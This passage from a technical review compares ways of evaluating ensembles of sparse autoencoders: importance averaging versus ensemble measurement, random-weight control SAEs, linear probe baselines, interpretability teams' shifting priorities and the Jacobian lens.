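A researcher can also measure each SAE separately and average the results. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, studied the same choice for ordinary predictive models, where the aim is to find out how much each input matters. One common measure, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), trains a model with and without an input and takes the increase in error as the input's importance. If the members' shared bias cancels out of this comparison, then apart from sampling noise

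$$\text{error of the ensemble's importance} = \left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right) \times \text{error of the averaged importances}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the members' predictions. With eight members and a correlation of 0.5, measuring the ensemble cuts the error by 44%. Averaging the importances reduces their random variation but keeps the distortion from each member's poor predictions.

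Paillard and colleagues confirmed this on simulated data and then used blood proteins to predict the body mass index of 46,382 people. An ensemble of ten models explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for its individual members. The ensemble also gave clearer importance to two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat. When importances were instead averaged across the individual models, the error bars for these two proteins largely overlapped zero.

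The advantage nearly disappears for measures that scramble an input without retraining the model, because the errors before and after scrambling come from the same model and most of the distortion cancels. Deleting latents and testing the same classifier again is closer to this case, so the theory gives little reason to prefer the ensemble. The theory also assumes that all members share the same inputs, but each SAE has its own latents.

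For deletion tasks, it is therefore safer to delete each SAE's own top 20 latents at full strength and average the eight resulting scores. On Gemma, this should give about 0.096 on the third task, six times the pooled ensemble's score. The spread of the eight scores also shows how much the result depends on the seed. Paillard and colleagues' advice applies more directly to classifiers built on the latents of several SAEs. To see how much a concept matters, a researcher could match its latents across the SAEs, remove them all, retrain the classifiers and measure the error of the combined prediction.

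### Controls

A good score on these tasks does not prove that an SAE has learned much. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which one part stayed at, or close to, its random starting values. These are their results for one SAE design on Gemma 2-2B with 160 active latents, with standard deviations over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Detection with one latent | RAVEL |
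|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% ± 2.6 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Decoder held near its random start | 78.5% | 65.9% ± 3.5 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% ± 1.4 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% ± 1.3 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

The trained SAE and the one with a random decoder differed by 2.9 points in detection, which is about the size of bagging's lead over the expanded SAE on sentiment for Pythia-70M. Automatic interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with its decoder held near its starting values.

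These SAEs are still partly trained. Detection uses only the latents' values, which the encoder computes, so an SAE with a random decoder can still learn good detectors. The random encoder is the stricter control for that task, and it did 8 points worse than the trained SAE. "Near its random start" meant a cosine of at least 0.8, which still lets a decoder vector reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in Gemma's activation space. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs.

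Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with random weights as a different control. These scored much lower than SAEs on the trained model in most tests. The exception was targeted probe perturbation, though its scores are hard to compare across models because the classifiers start from different accuracies.

The fair random control for an ensemble of eight SAEs is eight partly random SAEs combined in the same way, because a larger pool contains more latents that match a concept by chance. Researchers should give the ensemble and the expanded SAE the same L0, or test both at several L0 values, and run each several times with different seeds. To support a claim about bagging, they should also compare the ensemble with the best single latent from eight uncombined SAEs, using separate labels to choose that latent.

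The last control is a supervised linear probe. For Gemma, it needs only 2,304 weights and an offset, while the expanded SAE and the ensemble each need almost 600 million weights. If the only goal is to detect a known concept, the probe is the baseline that other methods need to outperform.

### SAEs against probes and other tools

On the gender task, a score of 1 matches the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on balanced data. No option reached that score on any pair. The best scores were 0.80 on Pythia-160M and 0.59 on Gemma. Someone who has the labels needed to balance the training data would do better to train the classifier on balanced data directly.

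SAEs have done poorly in other comparisons too. In their review, Korznikov and colleagues cite *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which simple baselines beat SAEs at steering language models. They also cite a 2025 report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team of negative results on practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), eight members of that team, including Nanda and Engels, describe the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

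Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors need to inspect activations. Another is the need to investigate why models have misbehaved. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is easier. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

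Both teams' changes of priorities weaken the case for spending a whole budget on a more complete dictionary, although neither change is a test of SAE ensembles. Alternatives include collecting labels for probes and using other tools to read activations, such as the Jacobian lens. This lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, using the model's average response, over many token positions, to small changes in its activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a separate lens to each group and combines the lenses with learned weights. The weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, the new lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

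### Concepts nobody thought to label

A probe can find only what its labels describe. An SAE produces a list of latents for the researcher to read, which may include a concept nobody had thought of, such as the abbreviated country names in court citations that Paulo and Belrose found. The Jacobian lens also needs no concept labels, so it is a closer alternative to an SAE for finding such concepts than a probe is.

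The gender task does not test this advantage. It automates a method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and deletes those that should be irrelevant. The person could discover that a profession classifier relies on gender without suspecting it beforehand or labelling any biographies by gender. The benchmark instead uses a classifier trained on gender labels to choose the latents. Karvonen and colleagues report that this gives similar scores to letting a language model choose them, so the labels may not be needed for this step.

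None of the four tasks measures how well an SAE reveals unexpected concepts. A researcher could test this by hiding a known bias in a classifier, giving separate groups of people the latents of an expanded SAE, a bagged ensemble or a boosted ensemble, and counting how many people in each group find the bias in a fixed time. The group with the bagged ensemble would spend much of that time on duplicate latents unless the researcher merged them first.
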